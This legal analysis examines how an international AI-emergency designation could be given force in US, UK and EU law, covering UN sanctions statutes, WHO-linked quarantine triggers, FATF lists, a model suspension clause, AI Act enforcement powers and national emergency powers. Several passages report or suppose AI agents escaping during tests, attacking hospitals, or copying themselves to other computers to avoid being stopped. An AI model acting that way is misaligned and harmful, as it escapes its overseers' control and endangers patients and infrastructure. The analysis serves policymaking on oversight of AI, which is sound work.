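American courts do not generally apply Security Council resolutions directly. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a federal appeals court held that a resolution on South Africa's occupation of Namibia called on governments to act and gave private parties no rights they could enforce in court. The UN Participation Act of 1945, which is still in force, provides another route. Once the Council has decided on measures under Article 41 of the Charter, the President may, through any agency, "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications between the United States and a foreign country or its people. Wilfully violating the President's orders is a crime.

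The Act would not cover every AI designation, because a finding or recommendation by the Council alone does not trigger it. The President may also decline to act. Because the power concerns foreign dealings, it would probably allow him to cut off an American AI agent from computers in Ireland. It is less clear that he could stop an American company from running the same agent in Virginia for American customers.

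Congress can also reverse a President's decision to comply. In the 1960s, the United States used the Act to apply the Council's embargo on Rhodesia, where a white minority government had seized power. In 1971, Congress passed a law that reopened imports of Rhodesian chrome, in breach of the embargo. Opponents sued, but a federal appeals court held that Congress could override a treaty.

The British equivalent is the United Nations Act 1946. When the Council calls on the United Kingdom to apply measures under Article 41, ministers may make any provision that appears "necessary or expedient" for applying them. They do this by Order in Council, a form of legislation that takes effect without a vote in Parliament. In *UK Supreme Court quashes Statutory Orders implementing UN Security Council Resolutions*, the civil liberties group Statewatch objected to the lack of scrutiny.

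In *HM Treasury v Ahmed* (2010), the UK Supreme Court reviewed two orders that the Treasury had made under the United Nations Act 1946 to freeze terrorism suspects' assets. The Terrorism Order let the Treasury freeze a person's assets on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. The Al-Qaida and Taliban Order applied automatically to everyone on a UN list. The court noted that the freezes had no time limit.

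The judges struck down the Terrorism Order unanimously. The resolution behind it required states to freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts. The order's test of reasonable suspicion went beyond what was necessary or expedient to implement the resolution, according to *MOHAMMED AL-GHABRA* (2010), a note on the case by the law firm Tuckers Solicitors. By six votes to one, the judges also struck down the part of the Al-Qaida and Taliban Order that covered people on the UN list, Matrix Legal Support Service (2010) reports in *New Judgment*. That order gave listed people no access to a court to challenge their listing, and the judges held that the general words of the 1946 Act did not authorise ministers to interfere so seriously with basic rights. MacDonald (2010), in *Case Comment*, quotes one of the judges, Lord Phillips, as saying that the appeals concerned "the separation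 of powers".

The United Kingdom had a clear international duty to freeze the assets of people on the UN list, but the UK Supreme Court struck down the order that did so because Parliament had not clearly authorised such severe measures. The Treasury asked the court to suspend the effect of its ruling, but the court refused to take part in a procedure designed "to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Parliament passed temporary legislation two weeks after the main judgment. Most British measures that implement UN sanctions now rest on a 2018 statute with more specific powers and rights of review.

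The EU Court of Justice had reached a similar result in *Kadi* (2008). In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. EU law then froze his assets, and nobody told him what the evidence was. The Court said it could review the EU regulation that implemented the Security Council's resolution, though not the resolution itself. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because the EU had breached his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct these failings.

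An AI company could use *Kadi* and *Ahmed* to challenge a stop order that followed automatically from a designation. The government would have to show that the law clearly allowed the order, explain its reasons and let the company go to court. It could probably do some of this after issuing the order. In *Kadi*, the Court accepted that authorities need not warn people before first freezing their assets, because a warning would give the owners time to move the money. A warning could similarly give an AI agent time to copy itself to other computers.

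### Statutory triggers

The UN statutes apply only when the Security Council has decided on measures. A statutory trigger can give legal effect to a much weaker international act, even one that does not bind states. For example, an American quarantine rule, 42 CFR 70.1, gives legal effect to the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can detain a person who may spread certain serious diseases between U.S. states. If the person is infected but not yet infectious, the CDC must also show that the disease would be likely to cause a "public health emergency" if it spread to others. A January 2017 HHS regulation defines this term in five ways. Two depend on findings by American officials. The other three depend on the WHO's procedures. They cover any disease event that a country has reported to the WHO as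 a possible PHEIC, that the Director-General has declared a PHEIC, or for which the Director-General has issued temporary or standing recommendations.

A PHEIC can therefore satisfy one condition for detaining somebody, but it does not require the CDC to detain anyone. In *State of Texas v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (N.D. Tex. 2023), Texas and Oklahoma challenged the three WHO definitions, calling them an "automatic trigger". The judge agreed that the WHO alone could establish a public health emergency under the rule, but found that officials could still decide whether to impose a quarantine. HHS had never relied solely on the WHO definitions, so the judge considered the states' fears too speculative and dismissed the case without deciding whether the definitions were lawful.

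The quarantine regulations were still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Interstate Quarantine*. HHS's rejection of the WHO's 2024 amendments did not remove the three WHO definitions, because a treaty objection does not repeal a domestic regulation. But the definitions are an obvious target for repeal, so their current wording is worth checking before relying on them. A separate rule that the CDC published in May 2026 lets the agency's director decide whether to suspend entry from particular countries, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

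Regulation 507/2006 lets the EU approve some medicines on less complete data than usual. Among other categories, it covers medicines for emergencies, in response to a public health threat that the WHO or the EU has recognised. A WHO finding makes a medicine eligible, but regulators must still find that its benefits outweigh its risks, that the company will probably be able to supply the missing data, that the medicine meets an unmet need, and that the benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk of the gaps in the evidence. In an emergency, they can also accept incomplete laboratory and manufacturing data. The approval lasts for one year and is renewable.

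Regulation 507/2006 was still in force in December 2025, when EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new law for medicines. That reform replaces the wider framework the regulation belongs to, so the regulation's current status also needs checking before anyone copies it.

The European trigger relaxes a requirement for companies that want approval, while the one in the American quarantine rule helps justify detaining people. An AI stop order would restrict a company against its will, so legislators should expect objections like those the quarantine rule attracted.

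### Laws that deny foreign bodies any effect

In 2024 Louisiana enacted the opposite of a statutory trigger, a law declaring that the WHO, the UN and the World Economic Forum have no jurisdiction or power in the state. The law bars state and local bodies from enforcing or implementing any "rule, regulation, fee, tax, policy, or mandate" of the three organisations.

The law would prevent a Louisiana agency from carrying out a UN panel's order to disconnect a data centre. It might not prevent the agency from using the panel's findings as evidence when it exercises its own powers, since a finding that an event has happened is not obviously a rule, policy or mandate. The law also would not cover an AI institution outside the UN, and some proposals made in 2026 could lead to one.

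Louisiana's law does not bind federal agencies. If Congress created a trigger for AI emergencies, federal law would prevail over Louisiana's, and a federal agency could order a data centre in Louisiana to suspend a system. The agency could not compel Louisiana officials to help, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme.

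Congress set a milder limit when it authorised American membership of the WHO in 1948, stating that nothing in the WHO's constitution commits the United States to enact any specific legislative programme. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Petition for Rulemaking*, which 15 states submitted to HHS in 2022, relied on this provision to argue that the WHO definitions in the quarantine rule were unlawful. That probably stretches the wording too far, since the provision covers only commitments to legislate and does not stop an American agency from choosing to use the WHO's findings. But the petition shows that a trigger is more open to legal challenge when an agency writes it into its own regulations than when Congress puts it in a statute.

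### How regulators came to follow the Financial Action Task Force

A non-binding designation can have strong effects if enough national laws refer to it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering, but no treaty gives it power over states. It publishes two lists, normally three times a year. The "blacklist" names countries with the most serious failings, such as North Korea and Iran, for which the FATF calls for countermeasures or extra checks. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to correct weaknesses under closer monitoring.

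Since January 2024, Britain's money laundering regulations have defined a high-risk country as one on the FATF's current lists. When the FATF adds a country, British banks must make extra checks on certain business connected with it, and their regulators must supervise those checks, without a new decision by a minister. The rule gave the grey list more force than the FATF intended, because the FATF does not call for extra checks on every grey-listed country. In 2025 the Treasury proposed to limit the automatic requirement for extra checks to countries on the blacklist.

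Congress took a more guarded approach. American banks must make extra checks on accounts they hold for certain foreign banks, including those whose home country an intergovernmental group has designated as non-cooperative on money laundering. The designation counts only if the United States belongs to the group and its representative there agrees. An AI law could include the same safeguard, but a company's home state could then block the trigger when that company was responsible.

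Much of the lists' influence comes from banks and investors, who may avoid a listed country even when no law requires them to. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country is added to the grey list. Governments therefore change their laws to stay off the list or get removed from it. South Africa amended several statutes in December 2022 to try to stay off the list, but the FATF added it two months later and removed it in October 2025 after further reforms.

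An AI designation might work like a Financial Action Task Force (FATF) listing if cloud providers, insurers and large customers refused to deal with a designated system. They could act faster than a regulator following a formal procedure. But the FATF spent decades building shared standards and peer reviews, and its lists concern long-standing weaknesses in national law. For an emergency that develops in hours, legislators would have to write a reference to such designations into national law beforehand.

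### A model clause for AI

The following invented clause is for a country with a parliament and a national AI authority. It uses the same time limits as the model treaty wording in the previous section.

1. This section applies when the Panel publishes a finding that an event is an AI emergency. "The Panel" means the international body named in the Schedule, which only Parliament may amend.
2. Within 24 hours of the finding, the Authority must decide for itself whether a system named in the finding creates a serious and imminent risk to life, health or critical infrastructure in any country.
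3. If the Authority decides that it does, the Authority may order any person in this country who controls the system, or the computers running it, to suspend or restrict it.
4. The Authority must give reasons with the order. The person may appeal to the High Court immediately, but must comply unless the court suspends the order.
5. The order ends after 14 days unless the High Court approves a renewal.
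6. If the Authority decides not to make an order, it must give Parliament its reasons within seven days.
7. This section does not limit any power that the Authority has without a finding by the Panel.

The 15 states raise the main objections to such a clause in their petition. They argue that an American agency may not pass its decisions to an international body unless Congress expressly allows it, and that an agency cannot cure the problem by "rubber-stamping" the body's conclusions and describing them as advice. The Oklahoma Attorney General also objected that one of the quarantine rule's definitions requires only a notification to the WHO, so a foreign government's report could satisfy it.

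The model clause would address most of this concern because the legislature itself chooses the Panel, a report alone does not count, and the Authority makes a separate decision under a test that national law sets. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy for which a private company prepares financial estimates, partly because the federal regulator keeps the final decision. The same reasoning should help an agency that considers an international panel's finding but decides for itself. But American courts have not settled the question for international bodies, and a judge could still object if the agency approved every finding within minutes.

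Ireland's Supreme Court has also insisted on domestic control. In *Costello v Government of Ireland* (2022), it held that the government could not ratify a trade agreement with Canada while Irish law made the awards of the agreement's investment tribunals almost automatically enforceable. A majority accepted that legislation giving the High Court more power to refuse enforcement would solve the problem. The appeal in paragraph 4 of the model clause serves a similar purpose.

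The petition's other objection is that delegation weakens accountability. If the WHO decides that an emergency exists, a President can tell voters that the decision was not his. A minister could make the same excuse after an AI panel's finding led to the suspension of a system that hospitals use. Under the model clause, though, the national Authority signs the order, gives its reasons and must defend them in court. It must also explain a refusal to act, which the International Health Regulations do not require of a state that ignores the WHO's advice. If Parliament stops trusting the Panel, it can remove the Panel from the Schedule.

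Although the Authority makes the decision, the designation adds a deadline and a duty to explain inaction, and it gives a regulator without its own investigators some evidence to work with. It may also let the Authority use a power that legislators would be unwilling to give it for ordinary use. But a small agency with 24 hours to study an unfamiliar system would probably rely heavily on the Panel's view, so it could be less independent in practice than it is in law.

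The word "may" in paragraph 3 also lets the Authority refuse to suspend a system when a binding treaty requires the state to do so, which would put the state in breach. Parliament could change "may" to "must" and replace the Authority's separate assessment with a check that the finding is genuine and the system is in the country. This would make compliance more reliable, but it would also give the Panel the final decision and strengthen the objections about delegation and accountability. As a compromise, Parliament could use "must" but let the High Court suspend an order if the company shows that the Panel made a serious error.

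## What the European Union can order and what it leaves to member states

In *Medellin*, a binding international judgment had no force in American courts because Congress had not passed a statute to apply it. The European Union can avoid that problem within its own territory because its law is supranational. But its institutions have only the powers that the treaties and EU legislation give them, and for AI those powers mostly concern what companies may supply on the European market. The EU can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but no EU law appears to let anyone declare an AI emergency as such.

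### How EU law binds companies and national authorities

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) defines the EU's legal acts. A regulation, such as the AI Act, is binding in full and applies directly in every member state. A directive requires states to achieve a result but lets them choose how, usually by passing a statute. A decision is also binding in full, but one that names addressees, which can be companies, binds only them. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

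Choosing a directive instead of a regulation can delay enforcement by years. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, is a directive that member states had to write into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 states, including Ireland, because they had not reported that they had fully done so.

People and companies can rely on an EU rule in national courts if it is clear and unconditional, a principle known as direct effect. EU law also prevails over conflicting national law. The EU Court of Justice established this principle, called primacy, in *Costa v ENEL* (1964), and later required national courts and administrative authorities to set aside conflicting national laws. If the Commission lawfully ordered a model off the market, an Irish regulator could not rely on an Irish statute to let the company keep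 selling it.

Some national constitutional courts accept the primacy of EU law only within limits. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a Court of Justice judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, because it considered that the EU institutions had exceeded their powers. An AI company would more likely challenge an order in the EU courts, which protected Yassin Kadi's rights in the case over his frozen assets. The company would normally have to comply in the meantime, because a challenge does not suspend an EU decision unless the court orders a suspension.

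### Serious-incident reports

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable models that can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't set a specific number of days.

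A voluntary code of practice does set deadlines for a developer's initial report. They are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Article 73 sets binding deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or screen job applicants. The company must normally report a serious incident within 15 days to the authority in the member state where it happened. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* then requires the national authority to take appropriate measures within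 seven days.

These deadlines will have little practical effect for some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

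From those dates, high-risk systems must also let a person halt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure. In *The Law of Stop*, which also surveys forty AI governance instruments, Perez (2026) objects that such requirements rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may do so and who is accountable if nobody acts.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both a high-risk system and the model behind it will generally report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the member state where the company or its legal representative is located. If an American company had its representative in Ireland and its system harmed patients in Portugal, this provision would not require the Office to tell the Portuguese authorities.

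The Commission has struggled to learn about AI incidents in 2026, even though reporting duties are in force. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in Lisbon on 9 November that it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A shorter reporting deadline would not solve that problem, because the deadlines generally start when the company becomes aware of the incident.

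### The scientific panel's alert

The AI Act's closest equivalent to an international designation is a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The Commission appoints the panel's 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped lead the project that proposed joint emergency measures modelled on the WHO.

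*Article 90* lets the panel alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give reasons and describe the facts. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the European Commission may use its powers to assess the matter.

The alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission can investigate without one, so an alert mainly adds expert authority and public pressure. The example of an agent in Ireland that disables Kenyan hospitals might not meet the test, because harm in Kenya alone would not obviously be a risk "at Union level". The panel could argue that the same agent might attack European hospitals next.

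### Information requests, evaluations and withdrawal

The European Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. *Article 91* lets it request documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and answering is compulsory because the developer "shall supply" what the Commission requests.

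If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that host it. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

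*Article 93* contains the strongest permanent power. It lets the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", request a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may also ask the developer to comply with the Act, or to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the developer offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding instead.

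A developer that refuses such a request can be fined. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101 applies the same 3 percent limit to ignoring information requests or denying access to a model, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for those failures.

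A fine takes time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations. A company racing its competitors might also decide that keeping its model on the market is worth the fine.

In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and must also find, on a first look at the evidence, that the company has infringed the Act. This is the EU's closest equivalent to an emergency stop order for a general-purpose model. The provision sets no maximum duration for the measures.

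The interim power may be open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A company could argue that only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member-state governments, can create a power to ban a model before proceedings begin. A similar argument about general wording succeeded against the British Treasury in *Ahmed*. The Commission could answer with *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could take interim measures in competition cases even though the relevant regulation did not mention them.

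It is also unclear how the Commission would punish a company that ignored an interim order. Article 101 expressly covers failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim orders, so the Commission might have to fine the company for the original infringement instead.

The need for an apparent infringement is also a problem because a model could become dangerous even if its developer had followed the rules. The Commission could often argue that the danger shows the developer failed to assess and reduce systemic risk as Article 55 requires. That argument would be weaker if a criminal had stolen the model and altered it.

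These powers also apply to the company that supplies the model, not to the data centre that hosts it. In the Irish example, the Commission could tell the American developer to withdraw the model from the European market, but Articles 91 to 93 would not let it tell the data centre to disconnect the computers. A withdrawal might also leave copies running for customers outside the EU or for the developer's own use.

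### Which powers the Commission has used

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal information requests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

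The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies had replied by 24 November.

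In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far, so earlier news reports of an EU investigation seem to have referred to these requests. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a withdrawal or a fine, and the scientific panel does not appear to have issued a public alert.

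Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

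The Commission's reading makes sense for a model the company already sells, because the company's duties under Article 55 then clearly apply, but it is less convincing for a model the company has never released. If the courts adopted the narrower reading, the EU could lack power over an unreleased model when it escaped, unless another law applied.

An open letter from three European research and advocacy groups, which Uuk summarises, urges EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. The letter also asks for more capacity to check what companies report about themselves. Before enforcement began, Christoph warned that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small. Another obstacle is political pressure from President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

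### What national regulators can order under the AI Act

The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many of the best-known AI systems. This responsibility covers systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national regulator that suspects an infringement by one of these systems can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

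The Office can act faster. For these systems, it has the same powers that national market regulators have under the EU's product-safety rules. It can order a company to withdraw a non-compliant system or make it inoperable, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. The Office must notify a country's regulator before restricting a system on that country's market, but the regulator cannot veto the restriction.

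Under the same product-safety rules, the authorities can also require internet companies to block access to an online interface, such as the website or app through which people use a product, if there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk. This power suits a dangerous chatbot, but it would not clearly cover an autonomous agent that attacks hospitals and has no public interface.

National regulators handle most other AI systems under Articles 79 to 81. A regulator that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it against the Act. If the system does not comply, the regulator orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the regulator can ban or restrict the system on its national market, and must tell the Commission and the other member states.

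A member state's ban on an AI system takes effect before the EU has reviewed it. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object. If none of them objects, the law treats the ban as justified, and the other states' regulators must also take appropriate measures, such as withdrawing the system from their markets.

If anyone objects, the Commission normally has six months from the original notification to decide. If it upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the system. If it rejects the ban, the country that imposed it must lift it. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation, other states have only 30 days to object and the Commission has only 60 days to decide.

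Article 80 lets a regulator check a company's decision to classify a system as not high-risk and, if the classification is wrong, require the company to follow the high-risk rules. Article 82 lets a regulator act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is dangerous. Both articles depend on the postponed high-risk rules, so a regulator facing a dangerous system in December 2026 may have to rely on other national laws.

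The AI Office also needs member states' help to use its own powers. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help the officials and call the police where appropriate. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the Office must ask for it. The judge can check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot reconsider whether the investigation is necessary.

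### Whether the EU can declare an AI emergency

An AI event could activate several EU emergency procedures, which legislators designed for broader crises such as border closures, cyberattacks and disasters.

| Procedure | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Duties created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal market emergency mode, Regulation 2024/2747 | A crisis severely disrupts free movement or essential supply chains | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Up to six months, renewable | States face limits on the restrictions they can impose; the Commission can take further steps to obtain information and supplies from companies |
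| EU cyber-crisis arrangements | A cyber incident exceeds one state's capacity to respond, or significantly affects at least two states | National cyber authorities coordinate; the Council's presidency can activate a political response | No fixed limit | States share information and coordinate; companies have no new duty to stop a system |
| Solidarity clause, Article 222 TFEU | A terrorist attack or disaster clearly overwhelms a member state | The affected state asks for help | Until that state no longer needs help | The EU and the other states must assist, but each state chooses how |

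The emergency mode is the closest of the three to a binding EU designation. It has been available since 29 May 2026 under a regulation that the EU adopted after governments closed borders and restricted exports of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI agent that disabled freight and customs systems in several countries might meet the test for activating the mode, but one that stole data from a single company would not.

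Activating the emergency mode would mainly limit how states respond, for instance by preventing them from blocking exports of scarce equipment to one another. Like the International Health Regulations, it does more to restrain overreaction than to make governments act. It would not allow the Council or the Commission to shut down the agent. The Commission could take further steps to request information from companies and ask them to prioritise certain orders, though companies can decline them.

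The cyber arrangements would probably come into use sooner, because many of the 2026 incidents involved breaking into computer systems. National authorities cooperate through the EU-CyCLONe network. A 2025 Council recommendation explains who should do what in a crisis, but it is not binding. For a crisis with wide political consequences, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency can activate a procedure for sharing information and preparing joint decisions. The EU used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic.

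NIS2 creates binding duties even if nobody has declared a crisis. Many hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers must send a national authority or response team an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A hospital attacked by an AI agent could therefore alert its government before the agent's developer knew the agent was responsible. But the authority could force someone to stop the agent only if national law gave it that power.

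The solidarity clause covers man-made disasters as well as terrorist attacks, so it could apply to an AI event that caused enough damage. A member state can invoke it only after using the other means available, and only for a crisis on its own territory. No state has ever invoked it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France used the EU's mutual defence clause instead. Under the duty to assist, Ireland might receive technical experts from other countries or EU emergency funds, but those experts would have no authority over an Irish data centre.

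In public health, Regulation 2022/2371 does allow the Commission to recognise an emergency for the whole EU, which enables measures such as monitoring medicine shortages and buying supplies. If somebody used AI to create and release a dangerous pathogen, the Commission could recognise the outbreak as an emergency. This would help the EU treat patients, but would not authorise an order against the AI model.

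The Council might also write new rules during a crisis under Article 122 TFEU, which lets it adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" without the European Parliament's approval. In 2022 it used this power to adopt emergency rules on energy prices about three weeks after the Commission proposed them. Even three weeks could be too long in an AI emergency, and a company could argue that shutting down an AI system for safety reasons is not an economic measure.

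### National security, police and military action

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU must also respect each state's essential functions, including maintaining law and order. Article 2(3) of the AI Act also leaves national security to member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them.

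The exclusion does not cover a company's civilian sales just because the company also supplies the army. If a company sold the same system to the French army and to French banks, the Act could apply to the civilian version. The Commission could order the company to withdraw that version but could not use the Act to stop the army from using its own.

Governments cannot avoid EU law simply by citing national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), France and other states argued that EU privacy law did not cover rules making telecoms companies keep customer data for security purposes. The Court of Justice disagreed because the rules imposed duties on private companies. By the same reasoning, EU law could cover a national order that makes a cloud company suspend an AI system, but would probably not cover an operation by a state's own intelligence service.

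The EU has no police force or army to send to a data centre, and it cannot order a national grid operator to cut off the electricity, so those steps depend on national officials and law. The Commission also needs national authorities to collect a fine from a company that refuses to pay. Under Article 299 TFEU, they must confirm that the Commission's decision is authentic, and collection then follows national court procedures.

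If a member state refused to carry out its duties under EU law, the Commission or another member state could take it to the Court of Justice, which can order urgent measures. In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining coal immediately at Turów, near the Czech border, after the Czech Republic complained about damage to its water supply. Poland kept mining, and in September the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. The two governments settled in February 2022, and the Commission deducted the unpaid penalties from Poland's EU funds.

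The Turów case resembles a dispute between the affected state and the hosting state in an AI emergency. The Czech Republic obtained a binding order and a large penalty, but the mine stayed open. Kenya could not bring such a case against Ireland, because only member states and EU institutions can sue a member state in the Court of Justice for breaking EU law.

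## How national emergency powers differ from a designation

National governments control the police, soldiers and grid operators that the EU lacks, and most can temporarily widen their powers by declaring an emergency. Like an international designation, such a declaration is a formal finding that an event is exceptional. But a national declaration can give officials new powers over people and companies, while a designation does so only where national law already attaches a power to it.

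The table compares the two on five points, with the WHO's PHEIC as the main model for a designation.

| Question | International designation | National emergency power |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares it? | An international official or body, such as the head of the WHO | The state's own president, ministers or legislature |
| What test applies? | Criteria in a treaty, usually a risk to several countries | Criteria in a constitution or statute, usually a threat to that country |
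| What powers does it open? | Mostly advice to states; a duty to act only if a treaty attaches one | Orders to people and companies, within the limits of national law |
| Who reviews it? | Expert committees and other states; national courts review only what their own government does in response | The legislature and national courts |
| How does it end? | The body that made the finding ends it | It expires, the government ends it, or the legislature does |

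### The COVID-19 dates

The COVID-19 pandemic shows that states can use emergency powers independently of an international designation. China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January 2020. That day, with his expert committee divided, the WHO's Director-General decided not to declare a PHEIC yet. He declared one on 30 January. The US health secretary, Alex Azar, declared a public health emergency under US law the next day and backdated it to 27 January. President Trump proclaimed a national emergency on 13 March, six weeks after the WHO's declaration.

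The three emergencies also ended on different days. On 10 April 2023, President Biden signed a resolution of Congress ending the national emergency. The WHO ended the PHEIC on 5 May, and the American public health emergency expired on 11 May.

Each American declaration had its own legal effects. For example, the health secretary could waive certain rules of the federal health insurance programmes only while both declarations were in force, and this power did not depend on the PHEIC.

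The WHO may still have influenced the timing. Azar acted within a day of the PHEIC, and Trump's proclamation cited the WHO's 11 March statement that the outbreak was a pandemic, although the word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the International Health Regulations at the time. But a government can also decline to follow the WHO. When the WHO declared a PHEIC over mpox in August 2024, the US health department did not declare a new public health emergency.

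The same would hold for AI unless national law tied emergency powers to the designation. Otherwise, a state's emergency orders would not lapse just because an international panel decided that the danger had passed.

### The United States

Many statutory emergency powers in the United States are dormant until the President declares a national emergency. A Senate committee identified about 470 emergency provisions in 1973, most of them dormant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). At the time, a single proclamation could activate all the dormant powers. Congress ended that practice with the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

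The U.S. National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, so the President has wide discretion to declare one. But the Act requires him to name the statutes he intends to use before he or other officials can exercise the emergency powers in them. He can add more statutes later by executive order. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it during the 90 days before the anniversary.

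Presidents routinely renew emergencies. The one President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. Congress can end an emergency early, but since 1985 it has needed a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border, partly to pay for a wall with military construction money, and vetoed both resolutions Congress passed to end it.

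Presidents activate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 more often than any other emergency statute. It lets the President block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. The President can use it only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President must also make a new declaration for each new threat.

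In the case of the agent in Ireland, the President could argue that the threat comes from abroad, because the computers are there, and that it damages American foreign policy. He could then forbid the American developer from dealing with the Irish data centre. If the same agent ran in Virginia and attacked American hospitals, his argument would be much weaker. He might point to the company's foreign investors, but they would not make the threat itself foreign. IEEPA therefore fits poorly when an American company loses control of its own system at home.

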